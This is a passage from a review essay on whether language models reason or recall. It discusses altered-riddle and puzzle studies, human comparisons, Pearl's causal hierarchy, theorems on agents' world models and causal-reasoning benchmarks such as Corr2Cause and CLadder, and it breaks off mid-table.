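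Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models on the versions with new names and numbers. Fifty versions of one problem share much of its difficulty, so they provide less evidence than 50 unrelated problems. After allowing for this, the researchers found a statistically significant drop in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which explained half of these cases. This considerably weakens the original conclusion, although a test based on 100 problems could miss a small drop. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses.

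Later models handle many such changes well. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models. The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled rewording and irrelevant context well. But when a problem had an impossible premise, all four usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They were much better at identifying missing information.

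### The Riddle Riddle study

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested models and people on altered riddles. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve.

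Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times. The researchers prompted them for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults, recruited through Princeton University, each answered three real and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. The researchers excluded answers to riddles that participants already knew.

The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The overall averages were almost the same, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people, so a single score would have hidden the difference. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating the question as a trick. People more often made the opposite mistake, with 57.6% of their errors on real riddles coming from taking the question literally.

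To test for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each real riddle and asked it to complete the text word for word. The table shows how often the models came close to the original wording, along with their accuracy.

| | Continued almost word for word | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
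| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them, but this alone proves little, because a more capable model might do better at both. The results for individual riddles are more convincing. When a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower, whereas general ability should have raised both.

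However, memorising a riddle doesn't make the mistake inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered far more of the altered ones correctly. It looked for a trick in about 3% of its answers to the altered riddles, compared with about 78% for Claude. This is strong evidence against the view that language models in general cannot distinguish what a riddle requires from what it looks like.

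The comparison with humans is less clear than it seems because the researchers excluded familiar riddles, and so compared models that knew many of the originals with people who mostly did not. People who know the cowboy riddle by heart might also say that the horse is called Monday, or miss the change. Some of the altered questions are also strange. In one, a boat is filled with people and has more than a single person on board, and the reader has to explain how that is possible. The expected answer is that the boat is full of people, but the wording implies that something needs explaining.

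Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but later accepted other valid ones, such as the cowboy leaving on a Monday on a horse called Sunday. The main result, that models did worse on the altered riddles and people did better, holds under either rule.

### With extended reasoning

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models used extended reasoning. They switched it off for Qwen3.5 and kept the default settings for the others. But Greenblatt could not completely switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in the two-hop tests, so the Gemini models in this study may have used hidden reasoning too, which might have contributed to Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Either way, the study doesn't show how the other models would do if they could reconsider their first answer.

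Other tests have compared models with and without extended reasoning, with mixed results. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese. In one, two cars drive towards each other from cities 300 kilometres apart, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 77% to 80% on the original problems but fell from 27% to 25% on the altered ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 74% to 82% on the originals and from 21% to 24% on the altered ones. Each comparison uses the same model in both conditions, so the results are good evidence that longer reasoning did not solve the problem in early 2025.

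Malek and colleagues got more encouraging results with 97 puzzles they had made trivial. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75% on the originals to 20% on the trivial versions, but that of o3, a later reasoning model, fell only from 88% to 74%. Similarly, in *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found that o3 solved 60% of 149 altered puzzles and GPT-4o solved 30%. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than their use of reasoning, so the improvement may have other causes.

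Longer reasoning can even give a model more opportunity to turn a changed problem back into the familiar one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a model given a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which a condition makes the rabbits "permanently infertile". The model read the condition, changed it to "temporarily infertile", and solved the usual puzzle. None of these tests includes the reasoning models of late 2026, which do much better on unfamiliar games and open mathematical problems.

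### People and familiar content

One reply is that people also rely on familiar content. In a 1981 experiment, psychologists asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered two, although they knew the ark was Noah's.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave the same short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. Some problems differed by a single word. For example, when Ali turns on the stove, soup on the stove gets warmer but soup on the table gets colder, and both people and models often got the table version wrong. People were right 71% of the time overall, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. When people in a second group were again shown the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes and sometimes defended them, so carelessness can't explain all the errors.

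These results show that sensitivity to wording doesn't distinguish models from people, but not that both use the same method. Studdiford and Lupyan found that neurons sensitive to specific content mattered most for making a model's answers resemble people's, but they could not examine people in the same way. The most accurate models also matched people's answers less closely. In the riddle study, people and models made opposite kinds of mistakes, which fits the weak form of the critics' claim, that the two solve problems differently. However, the difference in how well they knew the riddles could also explain much of this contrast.

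Human scores depend on the conditions of the test, too. An earlier study reported that people answered questions about short puzzle statements with 90% accuracy. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated the test with 120 people, half of whom could not reread the statement when they saw the question. That half scored lower than GPT-4 (81%) and o1 (100%). A transformer can attend to the whole statement while it answers, so a fair comparison must also let people reread it.

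### Assumed misprints

A model might also detect the change and treat it as the user's mistake. This can be sensible, since people do mistype questions. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two are to collide. The expected answer is zero, because all the ants go the same way. One model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and gave 3/4, the answer to the original puzzle. "Randomly" makes little sense when there is only one choice, so this answer is weak evidence that the model failed to read the question.

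Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. Without this instruction, accuracy was on average 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. With it, the difference was still 47 points, so the models' assumption that the changes were misprints seems to explain only a small part of the failures. The instruction also made models too strict about wording. For example, they refused to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness. As a result, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%.

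A related defence is that looking for a trick is reasonable because riddle-like questions usually contain one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whatever this strategy is called, the models failed to check whether the question needed it. Their reply is convincing for the cowboy who leaves on Monday, where the literal answer is obvious and complete, but less so for questions that ask how something ordinary is possible. The request for one definitive answer also discouraged models from mentioning that a question looked like a misquoted riddle.

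### Performance and capacity

A model that answers a problem wrongly under one prompt may still be capable of solving it. Malek and colleagues tested this with 64 of their trivial puzzles by changing the setting and wording while keeping the logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams when they meet. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 53% to 70%. Evidently, the models could do the reasoning for the problems they solved only in the new wording, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle had interfered with it. For o3, accuracy rose only from 75% to 80%, or about three puzzles.

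Examples can also reveal some hidden ability. When Yan and colleagues showed nine models five other altered problems with their solutions, accuracy rose by about 10 points on average, and o1's rose from 30% to 44%. Most of the gap remained. Results with examples are also harder to interpret, because the model can learn from the examples to expect a changed condition.

The same caution applies to people, whose failures on real riddles don't show that they can't think of unusual interpretations. A failure under an ordinary prompt is still evidence about reliability, because people who rely on a model need it to detect a changed condition without a warning. But it is much weaker evidence for the strong form of the critics' claim, that such systems cannot acquire the machinery at all.

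### What a test has to control

To find out why a model fails on an altered problem, an experiment needs further comparisons.

| Possible explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the original | Put the same logic in unfamiliar words | Accuracy rises |
| The model can't do the reasoning | Use unfamiliar words, several prompts and extended reasoning | Accuracy stays low throughout |
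| The model assumes a misprint | Say that the wording is intentional, or let the model report suspected mistakes | Accuracy rises, or the model mentions the change |
| The prompt leaves too little room for reasoning | Run the same model with extended reasoning on and off | Accuracy rises when it is on |
| The altered problem is harder | Match the size of the numbers and the number of steps | The difference disappears |

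The number of steps matters because models can fail on longer puzzles for reasons unrelated to memory. Researchers also need to give every instruction with the original problems, to detect side effects like those Yan and colleagues found. They need many different problems, since new versions of the same one add little independent evidence. The alterations need to be unpublished, because published ones may enter the training data of later models.

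To compare people with models, researchers should give both the same text and instructions, and let people reread the text. Some of the people should also learn the original riddles and their solutions beforehand. If this group then treated the altered versions as trick questions as often as the models do, familiarity would explain much of the difference between people and models.

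## What text can teach about cause and effect

Altered puzzles test whether a model notices a changed condition. To answer a causal question, a model must predict what else would change if someone changed a condition in the world. Some critics argue that no amount of text can teach a system to do this. Their argument is the best theoretical one for the strong form of their claim, and it draws on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed a mathematical language for cause and effect.

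### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge with everyday questions. The first level is association, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. The answer depends on P(Y | X), the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to be true. The second level is intervention, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache. Here the answer is P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X true. The third level is counterfactual, such as whether my headache would have stopped without the aspirin, given that I took one and the headache stopped.

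Answers at the first two levels can be very different. Suppose someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) = 1. But if the person always reports a sum of 2, whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 only one time in six, so P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) = 1/6.

Calculating the second number requires knowing how the values arise. A structural causal model specifies this with a rule for computing each variable from other variables and unobserved background factors. The operation do(X = x) deletes the rule for X, sets X to x, and leaves all the other rules unchanged.

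Even a perfect experiment may not settle a counterfactual question. Suppose that in a trial, half of the treated patients recover and half die, and the same is true of the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have recovered. If a treated patient died, the treatment made no difference in the first case but caused the death in the second.

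### Kidney stones

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986) reported that open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of patients, while a less invasive operation succeeded in 83%. When the patients are divided by the size of their stones, open surgery has the higher success rate in each group.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
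| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better with small stones and with large ones. Its overall success rate was lower because doctors used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

To compare the treatments fairly, we can ask how often each would succeed if every patient received it. If Z is the size of the stone, the adjustment formula gives the answer:

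P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z).

The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X) is the same sum with P(Z = z | X) in place of P(Z = z). It weights the two sizes by how common they were among patients who received that treatment, while the adjustment formula weights them by how common they were among all patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so

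P(success | do(A)) = 0.931 · 0.51 + 0.730 · 0.49 ≈ 0.83

P(success | do(B)) = 0.867 · 0.51 + 0.688 · 0.49 ≈ 0.78.

After adjustment, A succeeds about 83% of the time and B about 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the raw rates.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the formula from two facts. Giving everyone the same treatment doesn't change how many people have small stones or how well the treatment works for stones of a given size. It only stops stone size from influencing the choice of treatment. The formula therefore gives the right answer here only if nothing else influences both the choice and the outcome. For example, if doctors also tended to choose open surgery for frailer patients, we would have to adjust for frailty too.

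Adjusting can also be a mistake. Suppose the same 700 records came from a comparison of two drugs, and Z was each patient's blood pressure at the end of the study. The drugs may work partly by changing blood pressure, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect we want to measure. If nothing influenced both the choice of drug and the outcome, comparing the raw rates would be correct, and B would be better. The numbers are the same in both cases, so analyzing them alone can't show which treatment to choose.

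### Why observations are not enough

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For every structural causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. One of their examples amounts to a population with four equally common types of patient.

| Type | Gets the treatment | Recovers | Would recover with the treatment |
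|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones, so an observer who can't see the patients' types would find no association between treatment and recovery. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the treatment helps patients of type 2, who currently never get it. The observer would see the same data if the treatment did nothing and doctors assigned it by tossing a coin, so more data of this kind would not show which explanation is right.

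This result, called the causal hierarchy theorem, also covers the step from interventions to counterfactuals, where there are exceptions, but a causal model chosen at random has zero probability of being one. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible. Observations can answer questions about interventions if we add assumptions about what influences what, as in the kidney stone example. The theorem shows only that these assumptions must come from somewhere other than the observations.

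### Causal parrots

Critics apply this result to language models because pretraining fits a probability distribution to text that the model did not influence. They argue that such a distribution captures only associations, so it leaves most questions about interventions open, however large the model. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as adding that the choice of training objective makes no difference if the system refers only to the data it has observed.

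Language models answer some causal questions correctly. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) propose that models can do this by repeating causal facts stated in their training text. For example, higher places are colder, and a researcher might infer the cause from measurements of altitude and temperature. An encyclopedia article states directly that altitude affects temperature, so a model that has learned from the article can repeat the conclusion without analysing any measurements.

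They call what the model learns "correlations of causal facts" and describe it as a loophole in the theorem. The theorem requires causal assumptions from outside the observations, but here the observations are texts that contain those assumptions. For instance, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79. The numbers alone don't show why, but a model trained on a discussion of them can reproduce the explanation that national wealth probably accounts for both.

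Zečević and colleagues conclude that LLMs "cannot be causal" and are at best "causal parrots." A model that repeats its training text would also repeat the falsehoods in it, which would explain why models are right about some causes and wrong about others. They offer this explanation as a conjecture, and it is plausible for well-known causes. However, their conclusion fits poorly with their own definition. They define a model as causal with respect to a question if it can give the right answer about an intervention, wherever the answer came from. By this standard, a model that has learned about altitude from an accurate article is causal on that subject.

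Lake et al. and Mahowald et al. mainly object that a learner can read a conclusion without understanding it. Most people also know that mountains are cold without having compared temperatures themselves, so learning from testimony can't be the whole difference between people and language models. A better test is whether the learner can work out the causes in a system that nobody has described to it, which it couldn't do by repeating what it has read.

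### Reports of experiments

The critics' argument is correct about a learner that sees only records of which treatments people chose and how they fared. Text also describes how such records came about. Suppose a report says that researchers assigned treatments by tossing a coin. The coin cuts the link between the patient's condition and the treatment, so, if the report is accurate and the sample is representative,

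P(Y | X, assigned by coin toss) = P(Y | do(X)).

The left side is an ordinary conditional probability, which a system can learn by fitting text. This probability is an association between parts of a report, but it gives the effect of an intervention in the world. The theorem still holds because it concerns observations of the system in question, whereas the report describes an intervention on that system.

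Lampinen and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing passive data from observational data. Data are passive if the learner had no part in producing them, and observational if nobody intervened. The results of an experiment are therefore passive data for a person or language model that only reads them, but they are not observational, because the experimenter intervened. The web contains many scientific articles that report experiments, and many accounts of programmers who changed one thing at a time until their code worked.

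This reply counters the claim that text can't contain the necessary information, but it doesn't show that models learn that information in training. A model must also distinguish sound experiments from careless claims about causes, which may be far more common. If nobody has experimented on or explained a system, the original problem remains, because the text has no results or explanations of that system to learn from.

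### Learning to experiment from examples

Lampinen and colleagues then tested whether a passive learner can acquire a general method for finding causes. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. On each of the first five turns, the agent could set a variable and see how the others changed. It was then told which variable to maximize and had to choose which variable to set.

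During training, the agent learned to predict the actions of an expert program but never acted itself. The program set each variable in turn, worked out the links, and then made the best choice. This resembles how a language model learns to predict text written by others. In every training episode, D had no influence on E, directly or through other variables, although the two could be correlated. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. An agent that had only memorised which variables affected E in training would have ignored D.

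The trained agent came close to the best possible reward in these tests. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched any of four simpler ones, such as relying on correlations or repeating the earlier action that produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed the agent which five mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations absent from training.

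These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The agent couldn't know from its training that D affects E in a new system. A further experiment confirmed that it had to intervene during the test because observing was not enough. It had learned from passive data how to get the missing information.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. The model read descriptions of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these properties, but it was not told which property mattered. It could find out by changing an object's features. In the four worked examples in its prompt, the property that mattered was always one of the same two, and the test used the third. Chinchilla solved the new case only when the examples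 included explanations and reasoning.

Explanations also helped when the rewards were ambiguous, by supplying causal information that the rewards lacked. The researchers trained other agents on cases where the rewarded object was unique in all three properties, so the rewards alone didn't show which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, while those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

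Chinchilla had no post-training, so its success is evidence that training on prediction alone can produce at least some causal strategy. The evidence is limited, though. Chinchilla chose from a short list of actions, and the researchers had selected the examples in its prompt for how well they worked on the two familiar properties. The other agents imitated an expert that made no mistakes, in systems with few variables and no feedback loops. Web text contains many failed and badly described experiments, and the study doesn't show how well a model can learn from those. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models that also learn by acting will develop more reliable strategies.

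### What robust agents must have learned

Another reply is based on what a system can do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain drug. Without trial and error, the doctor can judge which patients are most at risk only by knowing how the drug affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

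Their proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. As a simple example, suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, and we want to use its bets to work out the probability p that pressing a button lights the lamp. We tell the agent that someone will press the button with probability q and will otherwise unplug the lamp. The lamp is then on with probability q · p, so a good agent bets on "on" only if q · p is more than ½. If the agent changes its bet at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

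The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its success. Diagnosing a patient fits this condition, but steering a car does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent knows what has changed, and its expected result is within a small amount δ, called the regret, of the best possible one.
- This holds for every "local" change, meaning one that fixes or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and for random mixtures of such changes.

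If δ is zero, the decisions determine the whole causal model of everything that affects success, except in rare, finely balanced cases. If δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links.

The last condition is very demanding, and nobody has shown that a language model meets it. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model. Their theorem doesn't explain how an agent could learn a causal model. They point out that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no training method can produce a robust agent from those data. The theorem supports part of the critics' argument, because it implies that a model that has learned only associations can't be robust. But it also means that sufficient robustness would be evidence of causal knowledge,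 whatever the training objective.

### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the approach to agents whose actions change their environment. Here the agent pursues different goals in the same environment. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent sees the full state of the environment, which has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

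Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. By offering the agent choices between goals and seeing which it pursues, one can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is ½ and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth for n = 101 and within 0.01 for n = 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked on agents that failed completely at some goals, if they did well on average.

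This doesn't hold for an agent that pursues only goals it can reach in one step. Its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. This exception concerns agents that output only an action. A base model also works one step at a time, predicting a single token, but it outputs probabilities, which are already a predictive model of text. Predicting one token at a time therefore doesn't show that it lacks a world model.

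A world model in this sense predicts what follows from an action, which is less than a full causal model. For example, if two variables always change in the same time step, the model may predict both correctly without showing which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. They note that their proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

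### Models that read and then act

Modern language models often learn from text first and then by acting. A coding agent that changes a line and runs the tests has intervened on the program and observed the result. If reinforcement learning rewards it for fixing the program, its training data are no longer purely observational, so the critics' argument doesn't apply to what it learns about software. The argument still applies to systems the agent can't influence, such as a national economy, unless text contains the missing causal knowledge.

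The theorems about agents are also hard to apply to these models as a whole, because the models' abilities are uneven. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore replaces the requirement of uniform competence with guarantees for particular transitions. If an agent reliably achieves the goals that depend on a transition, its behaviour must contain an accurate prediction of that transition. A language model could thus have an accurate model of how a test suite responds to code changes and a poor one of how a patient responds to a drug. The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state, but most real tasks hide part of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such cases.

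Intervening is usually not enough to answer a counterfactual question, because nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. Software is a partial exception. An agent can restore a program to its earlier state, keep the same random numbers, change one input and run it again to see what would have happened. For patients and economies, a model has to answer such questions from knowledge of the underlying mechanisms, which it may have read about or inferred.

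## How language models do on causal questions

Tests of causal reasoning require very different abilities. Some cover causes that people have already written down. In others, the model is told which variables correlate and must infer what causes what, or is told the causes and must predict the effect of an intervention or what would have happened under different conditions. Some tests require the model to find the causes by acting. A model that correctly answers that smoking causes cancer may still be unable to work out how an unfamiliar machine operates, so a score on one kind of test is weak evidence of performance on the others.

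### Known causes

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 108 pairs of real variables such as the age and shell length of abalone. Researchers had collected the pairs for algorithms that infer causal direction from measurements. The prompts gave GPT-4 only the variables' names, yet it identified the right direction about 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method.

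To check for memorisation, Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 part of each row of the data set and asked for the rest. It filled in about 61% of the missing cells correctly, so it had evidently seen the data set in training. They argued that memorisation couldn't fully explain the results, because models also did well on data published after their training ended.

But a model can get these pairs right without memorising the data set. Anyone who knows that animals grow as they age can say which of the two abalone variables is the cause. Zečević and colleagues object that high accuracy on the pairs doesn't show causal inference, especially when the model never sees the measurements, and they note that the data set's creators don't guarantee that all its answers are correct. They are right about inference, but causal knowledge is useful in itself, and models have largely solved this kind of question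 as a test of that knowledge.

### Causes from correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, replaced variable names with letters so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each question in their benchmark, Corr2Cause, describes a closed system of two to six variables, lists which of them correlate and which are independent, and proposes a causal claim. The model has to determine whether the claim must be true.

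Suppose A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. Then A and B must both cause C, because any other arrangement would make A and B correlate, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose instead that A and B correlate but are independent given C. Three arrangements fit: A causes C, which causes B; B causes C, which causes A; or C causes both. The claim is true in only one of them, so it is not valid. This reasoning assumes that there are no hidden variables and that no effects cancel out exactly.

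Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model could score 85% by always saying no. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of valid claims that the model accepts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9% and a recall of 47.7%, for an F1 of 29.1. Random guessing scores 20.4 and labeling every claim valid scores 26.4, so GPT-4 showed almost no ability on this task. Fine-tuning raised the best model's F1 to 94.7. That score fell to 55.5 when the researchers paraphrased the claims and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X, so the model had apparently learned what valid claims tend to look like.

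Scores in 2026 are much higher. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) used prompts that explained a standard procedure for finding causes. With these prompts, GPT-5.4-mini scored 85.4, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, averaged 77.5 over three runs. Renaming or paraphrasing hardly changed the open model's score, so it was not relying on wording as the fine-tuned models had.

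Many of the remaining errors occurred because the models lost track of intermediate results. On one question with five variables, Qwen wrote about 47,000 characters, wrongly ruled out a link between two variables, and gave the wrong answer. When it was asked to write down the causal graph in a fixed format first, it found the link and answered correctly. This method raised Qwen's average to 86.5 and GPT-5.4-mini's score to 88.6. Qwen did worse when it wrote an analysis in ordinary prose before answering. When Sun and colleagues hid the original question text and swapped in a graph that implied the opposite answer, Qwen changed its answer 90% of the time, so it did use the graph.

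These models followed a procedure they had been given, so their scores show that they can apply the rules of causal inference to small systems, but not whether they would do so unprompted. Corr2Cause has also been public since 2023, so its questions may have entered the training data.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Zhijing Jin and another group of colleagues also released CLadder in 2023, a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Each question states the causal graph and the relevant probabilities, so the model only has to choose the right calculation and carry it out. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes this as a closed setting. In practice, people who ask causal questions rarely supply the graph.

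*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) quotes a typical question. Talent and hard work both directly affect admission to elite institutions, and among admitted students, the correlation between the two is −0.66. Does talent affect hard work among these students? The answer is no. Students can get in through either quality, so admitted students who are less talented tend to be hard-working, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the whole population. Statisticians call admission a collider because both qualities affect it.

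GPT-4 answered about 62% of the original questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. When prompted to write out the graph, identify the type of question and then calculate, it scored 70.4% overall but only 62.1% on counterfactual questions. In 2025, Vamosi and Forkert tested two open reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, on all the questions with a similar prompt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0% and Qwen3 scored 84.2%. When the two models criticised each other's answers, their scores rose to 87.5% and 89.4%.

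Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's software to generate 9,866 questions. GPT-4 scored 71.0% and GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning scored 94.7%. The researchers doubt that the improvement reflects better causal reasoning, because the software leaves patterns in the questions. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 87% using only features such as the length of the question, certain phrases, and the first, second and last probabilities.

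Clarke and colleagues also removed information that a solver should need. Removing the background conditions and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost never did after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". The researchers conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

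The results for separate types of question fit this explanation only partly.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Colliders, as in the admissions example | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Which variables to adjust for | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
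| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

The correct answer to a collider question depends only on whether it asks if one thing affects the other or if it does *not*. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should find these questions the easiest. But GPT-5.5 did little better than chance without reasoning, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 69.7% with reasoning. On the counterfactual questions with fixed rules, the random forest found no useful pattern, yet GPT-5.5 with reasoning was right 94% of the time. The simple shortcuts can't explain that score, though a large model could have learned subtler patterns than the random forest.

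The effect of removing the graph can also be interpreted another way. In most questions about the effect of an intervention, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer, and a competent statistician who had only those two numbers might compare them too. The results without probabilities are harder to defend, though CLadder's stories often match common sense, so a model could guess the direction of an effect from what it knows about the world. That would be recall, as with the Tübingen pairs, but it wouldn't require exposure to CLadder.

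Clarke and colleagues' other evidence comes from CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. They asked for one-word answers, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%, no better than guessing. If this result holds up, it is the clearest failure among the formal tests. But all the commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2% despite large differences in ability. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. The commercial models' similar scores could come from the prompt or from the way CounterBench words its questions, so the test is worth repeating with other prompts.

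It is also unclear how well people would do on CLadder and Corr2Cause. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* that CLadder requires college-level statistics and pen and paper. Corr2Cause is just as far from everyday reasoning. GPT-4's low scores on these benchmarks therefore showed that it lacked a technical skill, not an ability most people have.

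### Choosing an unusual tool

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that language models are best understood as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know. They call this imitation and contrast it with innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. Imitation can include modest generalisation. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one.

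In one of their tests, the task is to choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot works, because one can trace around it. In a separate question, the task is to choose the object that goes best with a compass, and the correct answer is the ruler.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the object that does the job |
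|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
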